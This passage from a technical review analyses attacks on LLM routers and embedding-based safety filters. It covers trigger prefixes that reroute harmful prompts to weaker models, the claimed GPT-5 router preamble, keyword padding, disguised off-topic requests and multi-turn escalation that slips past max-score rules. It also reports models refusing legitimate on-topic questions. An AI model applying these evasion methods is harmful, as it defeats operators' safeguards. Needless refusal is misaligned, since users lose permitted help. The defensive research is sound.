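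The thresholds make the safety results hard to apply to a real product. Zhang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each question set, so that half the harmful prompts went to GPT-4o before any attack. An operator would instead set the threshold using ordinary traffic. For matrix factorization, the threshold was 0.103 on the harmful prompts and between 0.160 and 0.262 on the three ordinary sets. At any of the ordinary thresholds, more than half of the harmful prompts would have gone to Mixtral without a trigger, and the same is true of the BERT router. This agrees with Kassem and colleagues' results. With these two routers, a deployed product would probably give more harmful answers before an attack than the table shows, and a trigger would add fewer.

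### A detector that compares messages in pairs

Zhang and colleagues also built RerouteGuard, a detector that checks each message before it reaches the router. They wanted it to recognize a trigger regardless of the question accompanying it.

They started with 11,557 questions that all four routers considered easy and made an attacked copy of each by putting a trigger in front. They then paired the questions, labeling a pair as matching if both were normal or both were attacked, and as mismatched otherwise. About half of the mismatched pairs consist of a question and its own attacked copy. The topic is identical in these pairs, so the detector has to learn what the trigger adds.

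One encoder embeds both texts of a pair, separately. A small classifier receives the two embeddings, their absolute difference and their product number by number, and predicts whether the pair matches. Training combines the error of this prediction with a contrastive loss, which draws texts of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart. For a text $i$, the contrastive loss is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{p\in P_i}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_p)/\tau)}{\sum_k w_{ik}\exp(\cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_k)/\tau)}.$$

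$P_i$ contains the other texts of the same kind as $i$, and $k$ runs over the texts that $i$ is compared with. $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count, and the weights $w_{ik}$ emphasize mismatched pairs that the classifier got wrong. The loss is small when $i$ is much closer to its own kind than to the rest.

RerouteGuard pairs a new message with four normal questions from its training data and classifies each pair. If at least three pairs look mismatched, it blocks the message. This takes about 0.009 seconds, less time than any of the four routers takes.

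The detector's accuracy was between 0.99 and 1.00 on balanced sets of normal and attacked questions. The pairing seems to matter, because a version trained to classify single messages also caught the attacks but flagged more than 85% of the normal MMLU and GSM8K questions, which differ from the open-ended questions in its training data.

The alternatives did badly. A perplexity filter lenient enough to pass every legitimate question missed all the readable triggers. Prompt Guard, Meta's detector for jailbreaks and injected instructions, flagged nearly everything. Llama Guard, Meta's detector for unsafe content, performed at chance, as expected, since the questions behind the triggers are harmless. A majority vote among the four routers didn't help, because triggers that fooled one router also fooled the others.

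RerouteGuard's false positive rate (the false refusal rate, for a detector that blocks what it flags) is less certain. The average is given as below 2.5% in the paper's introduction and below 4% in its conclusion. In a separate test on 11,421 questions that all four routers considered hard, the accuracy was 0.96. If those questions were all legitimate, the detector would have blocked about one in 25 of them. This is a serious mistake because hard questions are the reason for having a strong model.

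Zhang and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. RerouteGuard stopped every attempt by a gray-box attacker who could see the detector's output as well as the win rates. A white-box attacker with full access to the detector succeeded in 26% to 32% of attempts, depending on the router, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. These are averages, and an attacker who finds a trigger that works better than most can reuse it for every message.

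The white-box figure may also be too low. If the symbols in the paper's formula for that attack mean the same as in the formula before it, the search favors triggers that the detector rates as likely attacks, whereas an attacker would want the opposite. This could be a misprint, but if the experiment followed the printed formula, a properly designed attack should do better.

More importantly, Zhang and colleagues tested the detector only on triggers that send requests to the strong model. They trained it on easy questions because cost attacks target those, and they didn't test it on the 250 harmful prompts. It may well recognize safety-bypass triggers too, since some come from the same kind of search. But those triggers have the opposite purpose and would come before very different requests, and the researchers didn't measure how well the detector catches them. An operator worried about harmful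 answers can't rely on the near-perfect accuracy.

### The claim about GPT-5's router

In August 2025 OpenAI put a router in front of many more users than any earlier product had. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of models behind a router. According to Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025), the router used the conversation's type and complexity, the tools needed and the user's explicit intent to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

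On 19 August the security company Adversa AI claimed that a short preamble in plain English could make this router send a harmful request to a weaker model. In its demonstration, ChatGPT refused an old jailbreak, then answered it when the preamble was placed before it. ChatGPT refused when the reasoning model was selected by hand.

The evidence that the router was responsible is indirect. Adversa AI acknowledges in *PROMISQROUTE* that it couldn't guarantee which model had answered in one successful attempt. In the main demonstration, the company inferred from the speed of the reply that a smaller model had answered. As with Liang and colleagues' chatbot screenshots, the added text may have affected the language model itself, or the difference may be due to chance. Selecting each model by hand and repeating the request many times, with and without the preamble, would help separate these explanations.

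Later coverage added little to Adversa's account. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* presented the flaw as a discovery, but relied on that account and an interview with Adversa's co-founder Alex Polyakov. Zhang and colleagues describe the case as a real attack on GPT-5 and cite Adversa's own post. No independent team appears to have reproduced the attack.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have responded publicly to the claim about the router. It did respond to a different set of jailbreak tests, run by the security company SPLX. In a reply published by CyberScoop, a spokesperson said that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on an academic jailbreak benchmark and was continually improving its safeguards.

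The claim is still plausible. A router that responds to explicit intent is meant to let users influence which model is chosen. OpenAI has also said that its reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better than its other models. If so, there was a gap $h_w-h_s$ for an attacker to exploit, though nobody outside the company has measured its size or how often a preamble could exploit it.

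Polyakov recommends putting a safety filter before the router, making every model behind the router equally safe, or both. The filter reduces the number of harmful requests that reach any model. If the models were equally safe, rerouting a request would not help an attacker get harmful output.

### Routing as a safeguard

OpenAI soon began to use routing for safety as well. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to users who had complained that their usual model had changed. He explained that the switch was temporary and happened message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025).

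By October, OpenAI had switched to sending distressed users to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, so that they got help sooner. This applied to users who had selected automatic routing or a non-reasoning model (OpenAI, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025). OpenAI said that mental health experts had guided the updates. The model that reasons longest is therefore not always the most careful, and an operator has to reassess which model is most careful whenever the models change.

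For cybersecurity, OpenAI routes in the other direction, to a less capable model. In the version available in May 2026, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that check for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to GPT-5.2, which has weaker cybersecurity skills. The weaker model is safer here because the danger comes from the stronger model's capabilities. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. It is unclear whether OpenAI does the same for the models it has released since, or whether any of these classifiers use embeddings.

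A false alarm harms the user less when the system reroutes a request than when it refuses one. A security engineer with a legitimate question gets an answer from a less capable assistant instead of no answer, and a user whom the system wrongly flags as distressed still gets a reply. The operator can therefore set a more sensitive threshold for rerouting than for blocking.

The safeguard still depends on recognizing the request. Someone who wants the stronger model's help with an intrusion has to make the request look ordinary, as they would to get past a deny-list filter, rather than difficult, as in a cost attack.

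## Detecting jailbreaks by their resemblance to known ones

A topic filter can't stop someone who asks a bank's chatbot how to get into another customer's account, because the request scores as high on relevance as a genuine customer's question. To catch it, the bank needs a second detector that checks for signs of an attack. Most such detectors compare the message with a collection of known attacks.

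### What the detector assumes

A deny-list filter blocks a cone of directions around the embedding of each stored attack or forbidden request. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, the cone extends about 37° from that embedding. The filter blocks every message whose embedding falls inside a cone, including harmless ones, and misses attacks that fall outside all of them.

The toy embeddings from the bank example show how hard it can be to meet both conditions. Suppose the bank puts the account request, (1, 2, 2), on its deny list. An exact repeat of that request scores 1. The card dispute, (2, 2, 1), scores 8/9, or about 0.89, so any threshold up to that value also blocks the customer's dispute. A higher threshold covers only a narrow cone around the stored request, and a paraphrase may fall outside it.

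An embedding classifier can catch an attack that is far from every stored example if the attack falls on the attack side of the classifier's learned boundary. This works only if the features that separated old attacks from harmless messages also separate new ones, and a change in a single word can be enough to make that untrue.

Detection also depends on what kind of attack the examples contain. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit, the wording meant to get around a model's safety training, and a payload, the harmful request itself. Many public collections consist of exploits that work with any payload. The bank's account request contains only a payload, so a detector trained only on exploits may miss it. The bank would have to add plain harmful requests about banking to the examples.

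### Three hard cases

A security trainer at the bank pastes a known jailbreak into the chatbot and asks why it is dangerous. Suppose the encoder averages the parts of a message, the jailbreak has 80% of the weight, and the trainer's question has a similarity of 0.2 to the jailbreak. The whole message then has a similarity of 0.97 to the stored jailbreak, so a deny list will almost certainly block it.

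Detectors that process the text directly can make a similar mistake. *InjecGuard* (2024) reports that detectors from ProtectAI and Meta both flagged a harmless instruction containing "ignore", a word common in attacks. The paper's NotInject test set consists of harmless prompts with one, two or three such words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite detector's false alarm rate on this set rose from 1.8% with one word to 10.6% with three, while ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms. Detectors can therefore avoid being misled by stray words, although one that hardly flags anything would also do well on this test. Harmless prompts that quote an entire attack are probably harder to classify correctly.

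One remedy is to train on harmless messages that look suspicious. *CAPTURE* (2025) used a language model to write such messages for six subject areas and trained separate detectors for three of them, including stocks. A bank could do the same with questions that quote attacks.

In the second hard case, the attacker puts the account request inside a framing that none of the stored attacks used, such as an unfamiliar kind of story or a coding exercise. The request is only a small part of the message, and the rest can move the embedding away from every known example.

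In the third case, the attacker spreads the request over several turns. They ask how the bank confirms a caller's identity, then ask what staff do when a customer forgets the answers, and finally ask the chatbot to combine its replies. An anxious customer might well ask the first two questions.

### Two early studies

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, believed theirs was the first study to use embedding classifiers to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to override the operator's instructions. They pooled six public collections, removed duplicates and kept 467,057 prompts, of which 109,934 were malicious. They embedded every prompt with three models and trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the data. One was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting earlier errors. The table gives the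 AUC on the remaining 20%.

| Embedding model | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small (OpenAI) | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| gte-large | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

The choice of classifier affected results more than the choice of embedding model. Logistic regression did worst, and Ayub and Majumdar's two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear straight boundary between malicious and harmless prompts.

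The paper also reports a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.870 for the best combination, a random forest on OpenAI embeddings. Recall can't have its usual meaning here, the share of attacks caught, because a detector with this recall and precision for attacks would flag about 4% of the harmless prompts and have an AUC of at least 0.83.

The numbers do fit together if precision and recall are averages over both classes, weighted by their size, and if the AUC comes from the detector's yes-or-no decisions instead of its scores. Let $t$ be the share of attacks caught and $u$ the share of harmless prompts let through. Then

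$$\frac{t+u}{2}=0.764,\qquad 0.235\,t+0.765\,u=0.870,$$

which gives $t\approx 0.56$ and $u\approx 0.96$. The average precision would be 0.866, almost exactly the reported value. So the detector probably caught about 56% of the attacks and raised false alarms on about 4% of the harmless prompts.

Ayub and Majumdar conclude that their detector beat four public ones, with an F1 of 0.868 against 0.860 for the next best. But the public detectors' figures seem to be precision and recall for *harmless* prompts, so the scores are not directly comparable.

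Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, compared trained classifiers with a nearest-neighbour rule, using a smaller collection of 17,085 prompts, 1,580 of them jailbreaks. Both researchers worked at NVIDIA, whose ready-made jailbreak detector is also a random forest trained on embeddings.

On the held-out 20% of prompts, the best random forest missed 21.9% of the jailbreaks and flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts, for an F1 of 0.83. The nearest-neighbour rule missed 12.0% of the jailbreaks but flagged 3.1% of the harmless prompts, for an F1 of 0.79. Different thresholds might have changed which method scored higher, and the nearest-neighbour rule used a larger embedding model. The results don't show that an operator gains much by training a classifier.

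### How the studies chose their test attacks

Both teams split their pooled data at random, so the test attacks came from the same collections as the training attacks. In Ayub and Majumdar's study, one collection supplied 97% of the prompts before they removed duplicates. Removing exact duplicates leaves lightly edited copies, and people who share jailbreaks often edit each other's prompts. A random split can put one version in the training set and another in the test set.

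Galinkin and Sablotny also tested their detectors on two outside datasets. The table compares two of their random forests, which use different embedding models, with Meta's Prompt Guard.

| Test set | Detector | F1 | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own held-out 20% | forest, Snowflake embeddings | 0.83 | 21.9% | 0.9% |
| | forest, NVE5 embeddings | 0.82 | 23.8% | 0.9% |
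| | Prompt Guard | 0.45 | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| ToxicChat | forest, Snowflake embeddings | 0.28 | 81.3% | 0.2% |
| | forest, NVE5 embeddings | 0.33 | 29.7% | 4.6% |
| | Prompt Guard | 0.53 | 18.7% | 2.0% |
| JailbreakHub | forest, Snowflake embeddings | 0.96 | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| | forest, NVE5 embeddings | 0.62 | 0.3% | 14.3% |
| | Prompt Guard | 0.30 | 4.5% | 50.7% |

The two forests performed almost identically on the held-out prompts but very differently everywhere else. On ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot messages, the Snowflake forest missed four out of five jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny think some of the labels in that collection are wrong, but they estimate that the true number of jailbreaks is only slightly lower than the labeled number.

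Galinkin and Sablotny put more weight on JailbreakHub, which they called the most realistic test and where the Snowflake forest reached an F1 of 0.96. However, JailbreakHub and their largest training collection come from the same work by Shen and colleagues. A second training collection contained 666 jailbreaks, and the miss rates on JailbreakHub are consistent with a test set of exactly 666 jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which used what appears to be that second collection, notes that its jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' prompts. Removing duplicates also cut Galinkin and Sablotny's jailbreaks from 2,197 to 1,580, which suggests that the training collections overlapped.

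So the forest had probably trained on most of the JailbreakHub attacks. If it detected all of the 80% it had trained on and missed its usual 21.9% of the rest, it would miss 4.4% overall, which is the reported rate. This match could be a coincidence, since the NVE5 forest doesn't follow the pattern. Even so, the F1 of 0.96 is not good evidence of how well the forest detects new attacks.

### Attacks from outside the training data

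A better test holds out an entire collection. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 collections with 105,000 texts, trained classifiers on all but one, and tested them on the one left out. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 had an AUC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where training and test texts come from the same collections. With whole collections held out, its AUC fell to 0.912, which means it ranked 8.8% of pairs of attack and harmless texts in the wrong order, up from 0.4%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

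The drop occurs because a classifier can learn which collection a text came from. Six of the collections contained only malicious texts and five contained only harmless ones, so for these, knowing the collection is enough to label the text. Company emails look different from jailbreaks posted on a forum, regardless of what they ask for. A separate classifier identified a text's collection with up to 96.6% accuracy. The gap remained when Fomin looked only at collections containing both kinds of text, and several standard remedies, such as reweighting the training texts, failed to close it.

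Fomin's classifiers take a language model's internal activations as input, rather than the output of a general-purpose embedding model. An embedding classifier trained on pooled collections could learn the same shortcut, though the drop may be larger or smaller.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested embeddings more directly, using attacks on models that accept both images and text. For one source of jailbreaks, the detectors were trained on two families of attack and tested on a third. Classifiers that used general-purpose embeddings did worse than methods that used the attacked model's internal states. The paper concludes that access to those states is essential, but it tested only one embedding model, FLAVA, which isn't enough to establish that.

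A test set can also be less varied than its size suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) found that all the prompts in one of the twelve attack families in a released collection repeated the same harmful request with different endings. A detector could pass that part of the test by recognizing that request. The researchers built a replacement with 850 different requests.

### Scoring a conversation turn by turn

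The vLLM Semantic Router's contrastive score is a prompt's similarity to known jailbreaks minus its similarity to a list of harmless examples. An operator can correct false alarms by adding to the harmless list. For example, if the filter keeps refusing questions from a bank's security trainer, the bank can add some of those questions to the list.

The lists need to suit the product. The sample configuration in *Jailbreak 防护*, from vLLM Semantic Router's Chinese documentation, has five short jailbreak phrases and five everyday requests, on subjects such as the weather and sorting algorithms. A question about a frozen account resembles none of them, so its score is the difference between two weak similarities. Besides the default threshold, the documentation suggests 0.05 for more sensitivity and 0.20 for fewer false alarms.

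Liu and colleagues argue that the subtraction makes the threshold robust across embedding models. This is only partly right. In the simple model of the bias direction, where every embedding contains the same share $\rho$ of a common component, the score becomes

$$\delta(\mathbf{q})=(1-\rho^2)\left[\max_j\cos(\mathbf{r}_q,\mathbf{r}_j)-\max_b\cos(\mathbf{r}_q,\mathbf{r}_b)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the constant $\rho^2$, but the factor $1-\rho^2$ remains. A score of 0.10 corresponds to a difference between the text-specific parts of about 0.16 with nomic-embed-text-v1 and about 0.34 with sentence-t5-base. An operator who changes the embedding model should therefore still check the threshold.

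An attacker can also try to use keyword augmentation to raise a message's similarity to the harmless examples, which the filter subtracts from its similarity to known jailbreaks. Suppose a message has a similarity of 0.70 to the nearest jailbreak and 0.50 to the nearest harmless example. Its score is 0.20 and the filter blocks it. If the attacker presents the message as a request for help with an email, its similarity to a harmless example about emails might rise to 0.65. The score is then 0.05 and the message passes, even though it resembles the jailbreak as much as before.

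The router can score a conversation by its highest-scoring user message, $\Delta=\max_{m}\delta(m)$. Liu and colleagues say this works against gradual escalation because an attacker must include at least one openly adversarial turn. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from the same project, claims that the method catches multi-turn jailbreaks that single-turn classifiers cannot detect.

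The formula doesn't support that claim, because taking the maximum doesn't add up evidence across messages. If the three questions about identity checks score −0.20, −0.15 and −0.05, the maximum is −0.05, and the conversation passes. It would still pass after any number of further questions with similar scores. If one message reaches the threshold, a filter that applied the same rule to each message on arrival would catch it just as early.

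Checking the history is still useful when the filter hasn't checked the earlier turns. An application sends the whole conversation with every request, and the earlier messages may have gone through another route or an older version of the rules. Checking the history also keeps a suspicious conversation blocked, but a false alarm lasts as long as the message that caused it stays in the history. If the trainer quotes an attack in the second message, the filter may block every later question too, including one about opening hours.

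Liu and colleagues list multi-turn safety as future work and mention preliminary work on combining the scores from several turns. Unlike a maximum, a running total could respond to gradual escalation, but long, harmless conversations might also accumulate high totals. Liu and colleagues report the router's speed and memory use but no detection rate or false refusal rate for the contrastive method. The documentation recommends running it alongside a trained classifier and blocking a message if either one flags it, which catches more attacks but also produces the false alarms of both.

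### Adding each new attack to the list

Defenders don't have to foresee every attack if they can learn from each one quickly. Whoever discovers a good jailbreak usually shares it, and most attackers copy what others have shared. If the operator adds the first known instance to the filter, the copies should fail. The older documentation of the vLLM Semantic Router similarly advises operators who miss jailbreaks to add new patterns and retrain on recent examples. Updating an embedding-based filter takes little compute. Galinkin and Sablotny point out that their approach leaves the embedding model unchanged, so operators only have to retrain a small classifier.

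In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how far such updates generalize, using six kinds of attack that included ciphers, fictional framings and Crescendo, which escalates over several turns. The defender saw between one and 25 successful examples of each kind. In a step called proliferation, a language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each kind, and the defender trained on these together with harmless messages.

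The researchers then tested each defence on new attacks of the same kinds and on variants it hadn't seen. For instance, the cipher examples used the Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the variant used Morse code. The Crescendo variant disguised every message with character substitutions or an encoding.

The best defence retrained Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter language model that checks inputs. With one example of each attack, it reduced the success rate by 99.6% for attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for the variants. The embedding classifier, a logistic regression on all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also stopped more attacks than the original system, but its performance fell much more on the variants than the retrained guard's did. Proliferation roughly halved the success rate against the embedding classifier and cut the rate against the retrained guard from 12% to about 1.3%.

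Quick updates can work, but the evidence is weakest for the simplest kind that embeddings allow, which is adding new attacks to a deny list. Peng and colleagues didn't test a plain deny list, and it would probably generalize less than a trained classifier because each new entry catches only messages with similar embeddings. They also wrote the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting a message until the updated filter let it through. They warn that attackers who know how the updates work may be able to exploit them.

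Piet and colleagues studied the same problem over time, with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels, reduced the share of jailbreaks missed across the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. This worked as well as retraining with human labels for every message.

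Those results depend on jailbreaks changing gradually. If the detector already recognizes most versions of a jailbreak, it will learn the next version by retraining on its own labels. But retraining reinforces the mistake if the detector labels an entirely new attack as harmless. Change was also more likely to be gradual in the data, because the team simulated part of the traffic by drawing jailbreaks from a public website in proportion to their popularity, so the same popular ones kept recurring. The team also left out multi-turn attacks and assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

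Piet and colleagues built a second system to detect new attacks without relying on their resemblance to known ones. It separates the suspected exploit from its payload, combines the exploit with several other harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. If the model answers many of them, the system classifies the exploit as a jailbreak, even if its wording is unfamiliar. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the weekly retrained detector, but it found some new attacks that the retrained detector missed. Because it needs several model responses for each suspicious message, it is better suited to finding new examples than to filtering all traffic.

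All these updates begin only after someone notices a successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can identify harmful answers afterwards, and they caution against relying on updates alone where a single answer could do serious damage. The bank loses very little by giving away a Python script, so it can learn from a few failures of that kind. But the first person who gets into someone else's account may empty it before the bank updates anything.

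Updates also affect legitimate users, because adding an entry to a deny list can raise a message's highest similarity to the list but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, the false refusal rate can therefore only stay the same or rise. Every defence that Peng and colleagues tested refused more harmless messages after the updates, though the researchers considered the increases acceptable. Their harmless messages came from general chatbot traffic, where few people ask about access to another person's bank account. For the woman with power of attorney, every new entry about other people's accounts makes a refusal more likely.

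## Filters that compare a request with the product's purpose

A topic filter measures how close a message is to the permitted topic, and a few banking terms can bring almost any request closer to the topic of a bank's chatbot. The bank would rather know whether the chatbot is supposed to do what the user asks. For most products, the operator has already written this down in the system prompt, which tells the language model its role and limits. A filter can take the system prompt $S$ and the user's message $U$ as input and estimate the probability that $U$ falls outside what $S$ allows.

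### Reading both texts together

A cosine filter requires a bi-encoder, a model that embeds the request and the product's purpose separately. The model mixes the request's banking terms and its call for a Python script into one list of numbers before the filter compares the two texts.

A cross-encoder joins the two texts and runs them through one model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the score as

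$$s(S,U)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(S,U)_0+b,$$

where $\mathrm{Enc}(S,U)_0$ is the vector that the model computes for a marker placed in front of the joined text. In every layer, the vectors for "write a Python script" can take in information from "answer questions about accounts, cards and loans" in the system prompt. The model can therefore learn to base its score on the words that state the task and to give the terms around them little weight.

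The design doesn't guarantee that the model will learn this. If the training data contain no off-topic requests with added topic words, the model may learn to treat shared vocabulary as good evidence of relevance, and keyword augmentation will then work on it too.

According to *MetaEncoder* (2026), cross-encoders are consistently more accurate than bi-encoders. A cross-encoder must run separately on every pair of texts, which takes a lot of computation in a search engine with thousands of candidate documents. A filter compares each message with only one system prompt, so a cross-encoder runs once per message, as a bi-encoder does, though on a longer text.

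A system prompt can also contain rules that a list of example questions can't express. The bank could write that the chatbot may explain the paperwork for a power of attorney but must not help anyone get around an identity check. A filter that reads both the system prompt and the request could in principle apply this rule to the account break-in.

### A filter trained on synthetic pairs

Gabriel Chua and colleagues built such a filter at Singapore's Government Technology Agency and described it in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*. They wanted the filter to work before a product had any users, which meant they had no real messages to train on, so they asked GPT-4o to write system prompts for many kinds of product, with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. Random seed words and varied settings made the texts more diverse. This produced over two million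 pairs of system and user prompts, half of them off-topic.

They then trained two models, a cross-encoder and a bi-encoder, on some of these pairs. The cross-encoder started from a model for judging whether two sentences have similar meanings. The bi-encoder started from a small embedding model with 33 million parameters. The team added layers on top of it that let the two encoded texts influence each other before the final decision, so it was not a pure bi-encoder.

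The table compares these models with several alternatives on 17,201 held-out synthetic pairs. The paper reports precision $p$ and the share of off-topic prompts caught, $r$. The last column gives the false refusal rate, calculated as $r(1-p)/p$ on the assumption that half the pairs are on-topic.

| Method | AUC | Off-topic prompts caught | On-topic prompts refused (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
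| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 99% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 95% | 1% |
| Cosine similarity with a threshold | 0.89 | 42% | 1% |
| Nearest neighbours, six examples | 0.90 | 63% | 4% |
| Cross-encoder without fine-tuning | 0.73 | 93% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini as a classifier | 0.99 | 99% | 5% |
| GPT-4o told to refuse off-topic prompts | – | 97% | 6% |

At the thresholds the team used, the cosine-similarity filter and the fine-tuned cross-encoder both refused about 1% of legitimate prompts, which makes the comparison fairer than it first appears. The cross-encoder caught more than twice as many off-topic prompts. With an AUC of 0.89, the cosine-similarity filter could catch far more than 42% of off-topic prompts at a higher similarity threshold, but it would also refuse more legitimate ones.

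Most of the improvement came from training the models to judge whether a request fits the product's purpose, rather than from reading the two texts together. The fine-tuned bi-encoder, which reads each text separately, did nearly as well as the fine-tuned cross-encoder, which reads them together. The cross-encoder that had not been fine-tuned did worse than plain cosine similarity because it had learned to recognize sentences that mean the same thing, which a system prompt and a customer's question never do.

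The two trained filters also run at similar speeds. On an older graphics card, the bi-encoder took 0.027 seconds per pair and the cross-encoder 0.031. Chua and colleagues recommend the bi-encoder for long system prompts and the cross-encoder for short ones.

The cross-encoder's scores were also well calibrated on the synthetic pairs. When scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the prompts that score 0.8, for example, are off-topic. Operators at the agency typically refuse prompts that score above a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

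However, calibration on a test set where half the prompts were off-topic doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. If only 1% of the bank's messages are off-topic, and both kinds of message otherwise look as they did in the test, a score of 0.9 means about an 8% chance that the message is off-topic (odds of 9 to 99). The agency has used the filter internally since September 2024, but the paper gives no error rates from that use.

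### Harmful prompts with random system prompts

Chua and colleagues say their filters generalize to jailbreaks and harmful requests. To test this, they took prompts from four collections and paired each prompt with a random system prompt from their synthetic data. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each filter flagged.

| Collection | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 68% | 82% |
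| HarmBench | 83% | 99% |
| TrustLLM | 78% | 97% |
| Localized harmful prompts | 74% | 86% |

A request for help with a burglary is off-topic for a chatbot that explains health insurance. Pairing harmful prompts with system prompts at random makes nearly every harmful prompt off-topic, so the filter can flag it without recognizing any harm. The results therefore show almost nothing about how the filter handles harmful requests on the permitted topic, such as a bank customer's request for a way into someone else's account. Testing those would require pairing each harmful prompt with a system prompt for a product in the same field.

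If the harmless prompts in JailbreakBench also had random system prompts, most of them were off-topic, and a perfect off-topic filter would have flagged them. The paper doesn't explain how these prompts were labelled, so the precision it reports on this collection (0.76 for the cross-encoder and 0.84 for the bi-encoder) is hard to interpret.

The test is more informative about off-topic detection. The cross-encoder caught 99% of the off-topic prompts written by GPT-4o, but only 68% to 83% of the prompts in this test, nearly all of which were also off-topic. It caught 94% on pairs written by another language model, Llama 3.1. The filter had apparently learned some of GPT-4o's writing habits as well as how to judge relevance, so it will probably miss more messages from real users than the first table suggests.

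When planning the synthetic data, the team considered attempts to get around a product's scope. They report no separate result for these attempts, so it is unknown how well either filter resists keyword augmentation.

### Off-topic requests disguised as on-topic ones

Large language models also read the system prompt and the request together. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested them with disguised requests in *OffTopicEval*. They wrote system prompts for 21 specialized assistants, including one for a bank, and asked each assistant 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 exam questions outside it. A language model then rewrote every exam question to look as if it belonged to the assistant's field. About 99% of the rewritten questions still asked for the same thing, according to two automated checks.

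The table gives results in English for six of the models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | On-topic questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |

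Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that a model that reads both texts can identify the request behind a disguise. The other four models in the table refused far fewer disguised questions than plain ones. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, refused only 2% of the disguised questions. This is a concern because filters usually rely on small models. A small model trained for this one task might do better. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) reports good results from fine-tuning chatbots on synthetic conversations in which the user tries to change the subject.

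One successful attack can also make the next one easier. In an HR assistant built on Llama 3.3, answering a single disguised question cut the refusal rate for plain off-topic questions from nearly 100% to 53%. A separate filter that scores each message without the conversation history would not have this problem.

Lei and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. In one, they asked the model to reduce the request to its minimal form before answering. This raised the refusal rate for disguised questions from 28% to 75% with Phi-4 and from 4% to 37% with Llama 3.3, while the share of on-topic questions answered fell by four and eight percentage points. In the other, they added a reminder after the user's message to follow the system prompt. This raised Llama 3.3's refusal rate to 85% with almost no drop in the on-topic questions it answered, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse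 43% of the on-topic questions.

A filter could use the same idea by removing the packaging before it computes a score. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a system for harmful requests in which a language model rewrites the prompt without its context. The system then scores the original and the rewritten versions for risk. In borderline cases, if a rewritten version scores higher than the original, the system sends the riskiest version to the answering model with a warning. For the bank, a rewrite would ideally reduce the padded message to a bare request for a Python script, which even a cosine filter would refuse. But the bank would pay for a language model call on every message it rewrites, and the attacker's text could also mislead the rewriter.

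### Training on examples with added keywords

An operator can also keep the lightweight embedding classifier and train it on examples of the attack. Rzepka and colleagues suggest this but have not tested it. Their list of export-control terms would make such examples easy to produce.

The effect on a linear SVM is limited if the encoder averages the parts of a message. Let $\mathbf{q}$ be the embedding of the request, $\mathbf{w}$ that of the added terms and $\lambda$ the weight on those terms. Apart from the rescaling to length 1, the SVM's score for the combined message is

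$$f\big((1-\lambda)\mathbf{q}+\lambda\mathbf{w}\big)=(1-\lambda)f(\mathbf{q})+\lambda f(\mathbf{w}).$$

If the request scores −1 and the terms score +1, the message passes once the terms have more than half the weight. To refuse the message however many terms the attacker adds, the SVM would have to score the terms at zero or less, which means it would have to be trained not to treat a list of export-control terms as a permitted question.

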